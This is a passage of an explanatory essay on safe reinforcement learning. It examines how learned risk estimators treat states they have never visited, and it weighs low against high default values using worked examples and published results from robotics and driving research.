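# What Learned Risk Estimators Assume About States They Have Never Visited

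## How a risk estimator comes to have a value for a state it never saw

A risk estimator is a learned function that predicts how likely a situation, or an action in that situation, is to end in failure. Engineers use these functions to stop legged robots from falling, cars from colliding and chemical plants from exceeding their operating limits. Most of the research is in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of this field that tries to limit the damage caused by the agent's errors.

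Like any function, a risk estimator returns a number for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. The number it returns where it has no data is its default. Unfamiliar states look safe if the default is near zero and dangerous if it is near one. The default is often an unchosen by-product of how the table or network was initialized.

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a robot or the level of liquid in a tank. The agent takes an action in each state, and the world moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. A failure state is one the agent must not enter, such as a collision, a fall or an overflow.

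### Risk as the probability of failure

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, gave the definition of risk that safety work still uses. Their illustration is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes some limit. The agent's reward is the plant's yield. One could simply subtract a large penalty for an explosion, and the agent would then mostly avoid explosions, but nobody could read off from the result how probable an explosion was. It also seemed wrong to them to express a cost in human lives in the same units as yield. So they kept risk as a separate quantity:

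$$\rho^\pi(x) = P(\text{some later state lies in } \Phi \mid \text{start in } x,\ \text{follow } \pi)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of failure states, $x$ is the starting state and $\pi$ is the policy. Risk is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a harmless final state such as a goal. In any other state, risk depends on the policy. For example, a spot near a cliff is risky for a robot that wanders but fairly safe for one that walks straight inland.

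Other researchers define risk differently. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list the probability of reaching a failure state alongside the variance of the total reward and its worst possible value. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped 72 papers and found no general definition. The choice of definition matters in practice because a method that penalises variance can miss the danger completely. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the failure states as fast as possible need not have a more variable reward than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible.

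To make their risk learnable, they introduced a cost signal that equals 1 once if an episode reaches a failure state and 0 at every other step. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, and its average over many episodes is the probability of failure. An algorithm that can learn expected sums of reward can therefore learn risk as well. After each step the estimate for the action just taken moves a little toward a target:

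$$\bar Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(x,u) + \alpha\left(\bar r + \bar\gamma\,\bar Q(x',u^*)\right)$$

The agent took action $u$ in state $x$, observed cost $\bar r$ and arrived in $x'$, where its current policy would choose action $u^*$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor $\bar\gamma$ must be 1 for the estimate to be a true probability. Programmers often set it lower to make learning stable, which makes distant failures count for less. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that this underestimates the actual risk, so a discounted estimate can be too low even where the estimator has plenty of data.

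The training target includes the estimator's own prediction for the next state. This is called bootstrapping. It lets an agent learn about a distant failure without waiting for each episode to finish, but it also means the estimator learns partly from its own output.

Geibel and Wysotzki look for the policy with the most reward among those whose risk stays at or below a threshold the user sets. In one test, the agent moved about a grid of 36 cells, eleven of them failure cells along two edges, and each move went astray with probability 0.21. With the threshold at 0.13, the least risky policy kept all 25 other cells below it, while the policy that maximized reward alone put two of them above it. A table was enough to hold those estimates, but for a second problem, controlling a feed tank, they needed neural networks to interpolate between states. In a table, the entry for an unvisited state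 keeps its initial value, whereas a network computes a value for that state using weights learned from other states.

### From an estimate to a block

A safety critic is a risk estimator that learns by reinforcement learning to predict future failure or cost, and whose output serves to block or penalise actions. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built a system called SQRL around one. Its critic estimates the discounted probability that the agent will fail if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. For a state $s$, an action $a$, and the state and action that follow, $s'$ and $a'$, the training target is

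$$I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Once a failure has happened the second term vanishes and the target is exactly 1. Otherwise it is the critic's own estimate one step later, slightly discounted.

Training has two phases. In pre-training, the agent explores an environment where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. It must fail sometimes, because otherwise the critic would have no examples of danger. In the second phase, the agent learns a harder task while the critic filters its actions. At each step, the program draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, and picks one of the rest. If every candidate exceeds the threshold, it picks the one with the lowest estimated risk.

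In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two pits of lava, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. It fell in about 1 per cent of attempts while it learned. A simulated four-legged robot was pre-trained to run at 0.3 metres per second and then had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time, roughly a third as often as it did without a critic.

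Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the agent passes through in the second phase stays within the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is accurate for every state and action it has experienced, and that the pre-training data cover all the states and actions the agent will meet later. They make these assumptions for the analysis but not for the experiments. A robot that has to run a third faster will probably reach leg positions and speeds that the slower robot never reached, and the theorem does not cover those states. The paper ends by naming "out-of-distribution queries to the safety-critic", meaning queries about inputs unlike the training data, as an area for study.

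Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use the same definition of risk and the same kinds of target and threshold for robots that handle objects. They warn that learned models of the robot's surroundings can make optimistic predictions in unfamiliar regions and so let unsafe actions through. Their critic estimates both the risk and how much evidence supports that estimate, and a recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or the evidence too weak. This cut unsafe events by 13 to 57 per cent relative to earlier methods that switch to recovery.

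*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reports how often a learned critic let a bad action through in three simulated tasks. Of the steps followed by a violation, between 12.5 and 25.7 per cent involved an action that the critic had classified as feasible. These figures are an upper bound on how often never-visited states cause such errors, and probably a loose one. They include errors on familiar inputs, and some of the violations may owe more to what the policy did afterwards than to the action the critic let through.

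### Where the default comes from

A risk estimator can get its value for an unvisited state in at least four ways.

- The initial entry in a table. The program fills the table before the first trial, usually with zeros, and an action that nobody tries keeps its entry for good.
- The initial output of a network. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, note that the usual ways of setting a network's starting weights give outputs around zero. If the network ends in a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, an internal value near zero comes out as a risk near 0.5. The critic of Shithil and Liu has such an ending. Two networks with much the same starting weights can thus begin with very different defaults because of one line of code, though in either case training soon disturbs the initial value.
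- The network's generalisation from other states. After training, the output for an unvisited state depends on the data from visited ones and on how the network happens to extend the pattern. Rashid and colleagues call the exact manner of this extension unknown. An estimator whose data are nearly all safe has mostly low values to extend, which makes a low default likely without guaranteeing it.
- A rule for missing data. An estimator that divides failures by trials has nothing to return when there have been no trials, since the division is undefined. The programmer has to write in some value, and 0 is a common choice. A record system that reads "no reported incidents" as "no incidents" follows the same rule.

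A reviewer can find and question a table entry or a missing-data rule because someone wrote it explicitly. A network extrapolates its values for unvisited states, so no one enters them by hand, and they may differ from one state to the next.

### Why the same zero can be cautious or reckless

Zero looks like a neutral starting point. Whether it is one depends on what the number measures.

Suppose first that the estimate measures reward, and that rewards are never negative. Zero is then the worst possible result, so a default of zero is pessimistic. Rashid and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, worth 0.1 and 1. An agent that starts with both estimates at zero picks its first action at random. That action then has the higher estimate, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will repeat it forever, even if it is worth only 0.1.

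If every reward is negative, the same initial estimate of zero is the best possible result. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) describes agents whose estimates start at zero and whose signal is never positive. Whatever such an agent has not tried looks better than what it has tried, so it explores.

*Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) deliberately changes what an estimate of zero means. The method divides all rewards by the size of the first non-zero reward, then subtracts a small constant, $1-\gamma$, at every step. Over an endless episode, the discounted subtractions add up to 1, because $\sum_k \gamma^k(1-\gamma) = 1$. An estimator that returns zero everywhere therefore behaves like one that predicts a reward the size of the first non-zero one, although the estimator itself hasn't changed. In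 the Atari game Private Eye, where enemies bring negative rewards, the agent with this optimistic start took much longer to learn that a particular state was bad.

Risk cannot fall below zero, and lower is better, so zero is the most favourable value an untried action can have. If a system has separate estimators for reward and risk and both start at zero, that starting value is pessimistic about what an untried action will earn but optimistic about whether it will do damage. A paper on rewards and a paper on safety can therefore describe the same line of code with opposite words. The terms "low default", which treats the unknown as safe, and "high default", which treats it as dangerous, avoid this confusion.

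### A worked example

Take a task that lasts one step. An action either ends in failure, at cost 1, or ends harmlessly, at cost 0. There is no next state, so the update shrinks to

$$Q \leftarrow 0.9\,Q + 0.1\,c$$

with a learning rate of 0.1 and $c$ for the cost. The threshold is 0.15.

If the estimate starts at 0, the untried action is under the threshold, so the agent may take it. If the action fails, the estimate rises to 0.10, which is still under the threshold even though the action has failed every time it was tried. If it fails again, the estimate becomes $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.19$ and the threshold blocks it. Two failures are acceptable if failing means dropping a toy cube, but not if it means hitting a pedestrian.

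If the estimate starts at 1, the threshold blocks the action from the outset, so the agent never takes it and collects no data about it. The estimate then stays at 1 whether the action is lethal or harmless, unless someone outside the loop has the agent try the action under supervision. After $n$ safe trials in a row the estimate is $0.9^n$. Eighteen trials bring it to 0.1501, still just above the threshold, and the nineteenth brings it to 0.135. Even a harmless action therefore needs 19 supervised trials before the threshold allows it.

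The most important property of a default is which side of the threshold it falls on. A default of 0.5 blocks the action just as firmly as 1 does, and it takes 12 safe trials to bring it below the threshold. Small differences matter among defaults below the threshold. If the estimate starts at 0.06, the agent may still try the action, but a single failure raises the estimate to 0.154 and blocks the action, so a default slightly above zero halves the number of failures in this example. A faster learning rate has a similar effect. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm begins with a rate of 1, at which the first trial erases the default.

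A low default can also produce a lasting overestimate of risk. An action with a true risk of 0.10 is acceptable under this threshold, but one time in a hundred it will fail on both of its first two trials. The agent then stops taking the action and gathers no more data on it, so the estimate stays at 0.19.

### What "unseen" can mean

Papers use "unseen" for three situations, and a remedy for one of them can be useless for another.

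The simplest case is a state missing from the training data, such as a flooded underpass for a car trained only on dry roads. The estimator has no data on any action there, including braking, so it can only use its default value or extrapolate from dry roads.

Unseen actions in seen states are common, because data show what somebody did in a state and seldom what else they could have done. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, a 2025 robotics paper, describes how standard training produces this gap. The critic learns from a buffer that contains only the actions of a cautious safety policy, which may never grasp the bag in front of the robot. At deployment, the critic has to evaluate the actions of a task policy, such as dragging the bag along the table. Those actions were probably missing from its training data, even though the state was included.

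The agent may also have visited states that have since dropped out of the data. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience that discards the oldest entries. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) showed that when an agent gets good at avoiding catastrophes, new ones stop entering the buffer and old ones leave it. The network's estimates for those states then drift, and the agent returns to them and repeats the mistake. A large penalty does not help, because it leaves the buffer too. Agents that store their estimates in a table do not have this problem, because updating other entries leaves an old one unchanged.

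Lipton and colleagues address forgetting with a separate risk estimator, the fear model. It has its own store of danger states, which are the states that came shortly before each catastrophe. Catastrophes are rare enough for the program to keep all of these states. Half of every training batch comes from this store and half from a store of safe states, so danger states never become scarce in the training data. This doesn't help with states the agent has yet to visit. Similarly, a policy restricted to actions found in the data avoids unseen actions, but the restriction doesn't help if the environment puts the agent in a new state.

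### Chance and ignorance

An estimated risk of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty, which a threshold on the estimate alone treats identically. If an agent has taken an action a thousand times and failed five hundred times, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance, and another thousand trials would leave the estimate about where it is. If the agent has never taken the action and 0.5 is the network's initial output, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. A few trials might then move the estimate close to 0 or 1.

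García and Fernández make the same distinction between inherent uncertainty, which comes from the system's randomness, and parameter uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the system exactly. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues apply this distinction to risk. In a world without randomness, a hole in the floor is an "exploration risk", because an agent that has learned where the hole is can always avoid it. A robot that slips at random faces a "domain risk", which remains however much experience it gains. They also define a confidence function, separate from the risk, that is 0 for an action in a state the agent knows nothing about and approaches 1 as the agent's knowledge of the world improves.

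In Geibel and Wysotzki's definition, risk contains no ignorance at all. For a given world and a given policy, $\rho^\pi(x)$ is one fixed number, whether anyone knows it or not. Ignorance enters only with the estimate, and the estimate has no place to record it. (Some researchers avoid the difficulty by defining risk as unfamiliarity itself.)

### How bootstrapping spreads a default

Bootstrapping can spread the error from a bad default to states that have data. Suppose state A always leads to state B, and in B the policy takes an action absent from the data. The training target for A is then the estimate for that action in B, which is the default. The estimate for A therefore settles at 0 if the default is 0, and at 1 if the default is 1 and there is no discount. More visits to A don't change this, because they only show again that A leads to B.

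Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved a general version of this for agents that keep their estimates in a table and learn from a fixed set of data. Such an agent learns the correct values for a slightly different world, in which every untried action ends the episode at once and gives its initial value as the reward. That initial value therefore affects the estimate for every state from which the policy can reach the untried action.

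With neural networks the effect is less regular. Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents on stored data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same data at the same time, and the one that had not chosen the actions did much worse. In another, an agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon chose actions the expert never took, whose values the network had extrapolated too high, and its estimates of reward grew without limit. An estimate of risk that has to lie between 0 and 1 cannot do that, but the selection effect still applies with the sign reversed. A filter that falls back on the action with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick actions whose risk the critic has underestimated.

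Whether such errors get corrected depends on whether the agent can still collect data. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that an agent that keeps acting will try whatever it overrates, and experience will then lower the estimate. An agent with a fixed data set can't make this correction. When the estimate is of risk, the agent is more likely to visit states whose risk it underestimates, and it corrects the error by failing there. An estimate that is too high may go uncorrected even while the agent keeps learning, because the risk threshold stops the agent from gathering the data that would lower it.

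## The case for assuming low risk

People who favour a low default start from the fact that an overestimate of risk can block the very visits that would correct it.

A bank learns whether a customer repays only if it issues the loan, so if its model wrongly rejects a group of sound applicants, the bank never gets the repayment data that would correct the model. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, 2021) proposes giving current applicants a provisional label of "will repay", retraining the network on these labels and all the real records, and using the retrained network to decide who gets a loan. Many real defaults among similar applicants should outweigh the provisional label, so the optimism mostly helps applicants unlike any the bank has lent to.

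The general pattern is called the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that a bias against risky-looking actions remains even when the learner samples them less often instead of avoiding them entirely.

### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

Optimism in the face of uncertainty means treating the unknown as if it were as good as possible. Programmers had long used this rule as a heuristic before *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gave it a formal justification.

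1. The agent starts with a model in which every action in every state pays the maximum reward, $R_{max}$, and leads to an imaginary state that pays $R_{max}$ forever.
2. It computes the best plan for the next $T$ steps in this model and follows it.
3. It records what happens. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that pair as known and replaces the imaginary transition with the observed frequencies.
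4. It plans again with the updated model.

The agent needs no separate rule for exploring, because it always takes the action that looks best, and untried actions look best. The central lemma is that over any $T$ steps the agent either earns an average reward within $\alpha$ of the optimum or has a probability of at least $\alpha/R_{max}$ of trying an unknown state-action pair. The model never underestimates value, so the plan's predicted reward is at least what the best real policy would earn. The known parts of the model are accurate, so the agent can earn less than predicted only if it reaches an unknown pair. If $R_{max}$ is 1 and the agent falls short of the optimum by 0.1, it must have had at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching an unknown pair. The number of unknown pairs is finite, so these shortfalls eventually stop.

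The number of visits required before a pair counts as known matters for safety. The proof requires at least $(4NTR_{max}/\varepsilon)^3$ visits to each pair, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ the number of steps, $R_{max}$ the maximum reward and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. With ten states, ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, the minimum is 64 billion visits. This is a worst-case figure, and a programmer would choose a far smaller threshold, but any threshold above one visit lets the agent repeat an action that has already gone badly. A bad first result lowers only the immediate reward in the model. Until the pair becomes known, the action still appears to lead to the imaginary state where every action gives the maximum reward.

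### Assuming that unknown costs are low

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, carried this optimism over to costs. In their setting, the agent has to find the best policy whose expected cost per episode stays within a limit, without knowing the costs or how its actions change the state. For each action in each state, their main algorithm uses a lower confidence bound, the lowest cost that is still plausible given the data:

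$$\tilde d = \bar d - \sqrt{\frac{L}{\max(n,1)}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average observed cost, which lies between 0 and 1, $n$ is the number of tries, and $L$ is a constant that grows slowly with the size of the problem. For an untried action, the average is 0 and the margin is greater than 1, so the estimated cost is below zero, which is lower than any action's true cost can be.

Assuming low risk in unvisited states keeps the agent from ruling out the best safe policy by mistake, provided that no estimate exceeds the true risk. Any policy that respects the risk limit in reality then also respects it under the estimates. A high default can overestimate the risk of a safe policy and lead the agent to reject it.

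The drawback of assuming low risk is slow learning about danger. For a task with ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode, one cost limit and 1,000 episodes, the constants in the paper's appendix make $L$ about 36.8 at 95 per cent confidence. An action that incurs the maximum cost every time then still has an estimated cost below zero after 36 tries.

Efroni and colleagues therefore don't promise that the agent will stay within the limit while it learns. They bound the total amount by which it exceeds it. If $V_k$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$ and $\ell$ is the limit, then with high probability, and leaving out logarithms and a fixed starting term,

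$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, V_k - \ell) \;\le\; C\sqrt{K}$$

Suppose $C$ is 5. After 100 episodes the bound allows a total excess of 50, or 0.5 per episode. After 10,000 episodes it allows 500, or 0.05 per episode. The average shrinks towards zero, but the permitted total keeps growing, and every unit of it may be a real violation. The average is probably the right measure for a robot that scuffs its casing, but the total matters more if each violation injures somebody.

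The sum counts only excesses, so a very safe episode cannot offset a dangerous one. Many practical systems are based on Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty on cost during learning. Efroni and colleagues could not prove as strong a bound for these methods. They bound only the net sum, in which an episode that exceeds the limit by 3 is canceled out by one that falls 3 below it.

Efroni and colleagues knowingly accept violations during learning. Methods that stay safe throughout learning already existed (the next section describes some), but they judged that those built around a safe baseline policy do poorly in practice. Such an agent has to repeat the baseline until it has built up enough of a safety margin to experiment.

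### Exploring by the lower bound on cost

A program can count visits to the cells of a table, but a neural network rarely receives exactly the same state twice. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between networks instead of counts. Its method, ORAC, extends WCSAC, an agent that limits the average cost of its worst episodes, for example the worst 5 per cent.

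ORAC trains several cost critics on the same experience from different starting weights. Each critic predicts a distribution of costs, which represents chance, while the spread between critics represents ignorance. ORAC subtracts a multiple of that spread from the critics' mean to get an optimistic cost, and adds a multiple of the reward critics' spread to their mean to get an optimistic reward. It then shifts the agent's intended action towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost. The weight on cost rises when the optimistic cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. A cap on the size of the shift shrinks to zero over training. The optimism affects only which actions the agent tries, and the policy still learns from the risk-averse cost estimates.

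The clearest test is a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route normally costs 2, but costs 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long route always costs 4, and the limit is 5. With a guard in 15 per cent of episodes, the short route costs 4.7 on average, so an agent that considers only average cost takes it. A risk-averse agent should take the long one. WCSAC found the long route in six of ten training runs and ORAC in all ten. With a guard in 10 per cent of episodes, WCSAC found it in three runs and ORAC in eight. When WCSAC failed, it took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC overestimating the cost of the long route, which made it too cautious to take the safe path.

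The gains elsewhere were smaller. In PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task, ORAC's reward was 34.2 and WCSAC's was 33.8, at about the same cost. That difference is well within the variation between runs. In the harder PointButton1, ORAC reduced the average cost of the worst half of episodes from 11.9 to 9.6, below the limit of 10, with slightly less reward. When the limit applied to the worst quarter of episodes instead, both agents exceeded it, ORAC by more. In a simulated building with power cuts, ORAC improved the reward from −1,418 to −1,299 and stayed within its cost limit.

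McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC is designed to produce a safe policy at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration. This is a reasonable trade-off if the exploration happens in a simulator.

### Capping the cost of exploration

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) try to get the benefits of optimism with less damage. Their method, COX-Q, separates the direction of an exploratory step from its length.

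The agent explores towards higher optimistic reward when the estimated cost is within the limit. Above the limit, reward and safety may conflict, and a simple weighted sum could lead the agent further into danger. COX-Q then picks the closest direction in which the optimistic reward does not fall and the optimistic cost does not rise.

The length of the step depends on the critics' mean cost estimate, without the optimistic discount. If the remaining budget is 2 and the estimated cost rises by 4 per unit of movement, the agent may move half a unit. If no budget remains and the step would raise the cost, the agent doesn't move. Another rule shortens the maximum step when recent costs have been too high. Cost critics tend to underestimate, so COX-Q can also discard their lowest predictions during training.

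Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on simulated robots with speed limits, on navigation among obstacles, and on driving. The driving tasks were overtaking on a highway and turning left across traffic at a junction without lights. On the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q kept the cost incurred during data collection near or below its limit, especially from the middle of training onwards. The comparison included CAL, an earlier method with conservative cost estimates and no optimistic exploration, and a version of ORAC that used COX-Q's critics.

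| Task | Unsafe events in training (CAL / ORAC / COX-Q) | Collisions in 2,000 test drives (CAL / ORAC / COX-Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 / 3,215 / 1,665 | 186 / 97 / 99 |
| Intersection | 739 / 3,589 / 1,123 | 23 / 18 / 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 / 3,837 / 1,794 | 36 / 28 / 21 |

COX-Q had fewer than half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC. It also got to its destination, whereas ORAC ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 overtaking tests, so ORAC's 97 collisions there make it look safer than it is. Compared with CAL, COX-Q had 624 more unsafe events in training but 113 fewer collisions over 6,000 test drives. That tradeoff looks good if the car is trained in simulation, but very bad if a real car is trained, unless very many real cars will later use the policy. Each method had only one training run per task, so the smaller differences may be noise.

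A deeper weakness of the cap is that it relies on the cost critics, which have the least data on the states the agent explores, so it depends on the same default it was supposed to make safe. Li and colleagues say that their derivation assumes accurate cost estimates, and that the method does not effectively control the cost of exploration early in training, when data are scarce. In the navigation tasks, where costs are rare, the critics at first underestimated them and the agent exceeded its limit. Changing the exploration rule made little difference there.

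### When every known action is dangerous

Another argument for trying the unknown holds even if the agent has no long future in which to use what it learns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, base it on dead ends, which are states from which every policy leads to failure. A car too close to an obstacle to avoid it by braking or swerving is in a dead end, although it hasn't hit anything yet.

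Suppose a world has no randomness and every action the agent has tried in some state leads to failure. If the state is a dead end, the untried actions fail too, so trying one loses nothing. If it isn't, some untried action must lead to safety. An untried action is therefore never worse than the known ones and may be the only way to reach safety. But if untried actions have a default risk of 1, a filter that picks the lowest estimate will choose a known action with an estimated risk of 0.95 instead, however poor the evidence for the 1.

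The argument is sound, but it requires only that the default be lower than the risk of the known actions, so a default of 0.9 would be enough in this example. It also doesn't justify experimenting when a safe action is available.

Zhang and colleagues apply it just as narrowly. While training their safety critic, they avoid evaluating it on actions absent from the data, so that it doesn't overestimate how safe those actions are. Their recovery policy, which takes over when the critic blocks an action, can still try them. A variant limited to actions in the data was unsafe, because in some states the data contained no safe action.

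The new method's critic also assumes, when it estimates the risk of an action, that the recovery policy will take over afterwards. Recovery RL, the earlier method it builds on, assumes that the learner carries on alone. The paper's example is a beginner who drives off several narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and never learns to drive on them. With an expert ready to take the wheel, the beginner could practise safely. In PointGoal1, the new method earned 14.1 against 1.2 for Recovery RL, with 236 violations during training against 408. It had fewer violations in four of the five tasks, but more in the one with a four-legged robot, 706 against 546.

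Those counts exclude the failures in the critic's training data. The critic learned from two million stored steps, half from the training of an agent with no safety constraint and half from random actions. Zhang and colleagues wanted the data to cover many kinds of failure, which is easy to arrange in a simulator.

### When a failure cannot be undone

Apart from the emergency case, the arguments for a low default all assume that the learner can continue after a failure. The bank loses one loan and goes on lending. Efroni and colleagues start every episode from the same state, whatever happened in the last one. The driving simulator resets after a crash.

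A small calculation shows how much depends on this. A familiar action pays 1 per round. An untried action may pay 1.1 per round, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it always fails. Suppose first that a failure costs 50 once, after which the agent goes back to the familiar action. Over $n$ rounds, the expected gain from trying is

$$0.8 \times 0.1\,n - 0.2 \times 50 = 0.08n - 10$$

This is positive once $n$ exceeds 125. With enough rounds left, the trial is worthwhile however large the one-off loss, which is why optimism does so well in theorems about long-run performance.

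Now suppose that a failure destroys the agent. It then loses the familiar action's reward for all $n$ rounds, and the expected gain is

$$0.8 \times 0.1\,n - 0.2\,n = -0.12n$$

An agent with a longer future has more to lose from a fatal action. The risk also accumulates over trials. An agent that tries 100 unfamiliar actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being fatal, has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

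Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledged this limit and considered their results interesting mainly for worlds in which every state can be reached from every other. Their theorem also covers other worlds, but it measures a policy by its value from the worst starting state. If a world contains a state with no reward and no exit, that value is zero, so an agent stuck there still meets the theorem's standard.

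A low default suits simulation well because failures there do little harm and can be reversed. But some of what the agent learns is about the simulator. Li and colleagues attribute the high number of collisions in the overtaking task they used to other cars changing lanes instantly and without signalling. An agent could crash thousands of times in that task without harm and still have no data on a real driver who signals and drifts across slowly.

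## The case for assuming high risk and expanding from known safe states

A robot that learns on real equipment may not survive its first serious mistake, so many researchers prefer to assume that states it has never visited are high risk. Computer security has had a similar rule for decades, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called "fail-safe defaults" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this rule, a system should refuse access unless some rule grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

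Saltzer and Schroeder argued that rules should list who may enter rather than who may not, because omissions from the first kind of list are easier to discover. Someone wrongly left off it is locked out and soon complains, whereas an intruder missing from a list of banned people gets in, and in normal use nobody may notice.

This argument only partly applies to robots, because a robot may never discover that it wrongly refused an action, while a crash may reveal that it wrongly permitted one. The argument works best for rare failures. An action that fails once in a thousand tries has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 500 trials without a failure, so a wrong permission can go unnoticed for a long time. For common failures, the case for assuming high risk by default depends more on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

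Another problem, shown by the worked example in the first section, is that an agent that gives every untried action a risk of 1 never tries any of them. The methods below avoid this by starting from a known safe set, meaning states that someone has shown or assumed to be safe, and enlarging it with evidence gathered from inside it.

### Risk as distance from experience

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, built the high default into the definition of risk. Their agent keeps a memory of cases, each with a state and the action to take there. The risk of a state $s$ depends only on its distance $d$ from the nearest remembered state:

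$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s, s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

García and Fernández set the distance threshold $\theta$ to the average distance between successive states in a demonstration, so a state counts as known if it is within about one step of a remembered one. The agent can learn this risk function without failing, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's estimator needs examples of failure. When García and Fernández tried that estimator in a business simulator, the company went bankrupt too rarely for it to learn the risk.

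The method also needs a baseline policy that is safe but mediocre. The known set then grows as follows.

1. The agent starts with an empty memory. In every unknown state the baseline policy picks the action, and the program stores the state and the action. In a car-parking task, the agent took nearly all its steps from memory after 40 to 50 trials.
2. The agent now acts from memory but adds a little random noise to each action.
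3. If the noise carries it into an unknown state, the baseline policy takes over until the agent is back among known states.
4. If the episode earned almost as much as the best one so far, the program adds the newly visited states to the memory. It also replaces remembered actions with noisy variants that turned out better.

When the risk is 1, the baseline policy takes control, and the agent still collects data on the unfamiliar state. Episodes that end in a crash usually earn too little reward to be added to the memory.

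In the parking task, a simulated car had to drive around an obstacle into a garage. García and Fernández ran 500 trials at several noise levels and repeated the experiment ten times. At a noise level of 0.0009, the car never hit anything, but it parked hardly better than the baseline policy. At 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and earned the highest reward, but it collided 78.8 times on average, or in about one trial in six. At 0.9, it collided more often and earned less. A simulated helicopter showed the same tradeoff. Over 5,000 episodes at 0.0009, it never crashed, but its penalty for poor hovering was more than twice as large as at 0.009, where it sometimes crashed.

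Assigning high risk by default outside the known set did not prevent these failures, partly because the function assigns low risk by default inside it. A state one step from a wall has a risk of 0 if the memory holds a neighbouring state. García and Fernández acknowledge that if the edge of the known region coincides with the edge of the failure region, exploration will often lead the agent straight into failure. Known states can also become unsafe when conditions change. When García and Fernández raised the random error in the car's steering from 0.1 to 0.3 after the first stage, the car kept hitting the wall even with the exploration noise set to zero.

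### Being able to get back

A state can be harmless and still be a trap. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of skiers who avoid a slope because the valley below has no lift. Many theorems about exploration assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel make a version of this assumption into a requirement. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is acceptable if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

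$$P(\text{reach home} \mid \text{follow } \pi_o \text{ until recalled, then follow } \pi_r) \ge \delta$$

The recall comes at a random time, and the user chooses $\delta$. The probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

They also show why three simpler definitions fail. A fixed list of safe states and actions fails because safety depends on the whole policy. An action with a small chance of disaster may be acceptable once but ruinous if the agent repeats it forever. Requiring only that a way back exists fails because the agent may not know which way it is. For example, a robot that knows the way home is either up or left, but not which, cannot rely on finding it.

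The last is to plan with the average of the possible worlds. Suppose a robot faces a gate that is equally likely to always open or never open. In the average world, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of opening the gate, so the robot would almost certainly get through within ten attempts. In reality, it has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck for good.

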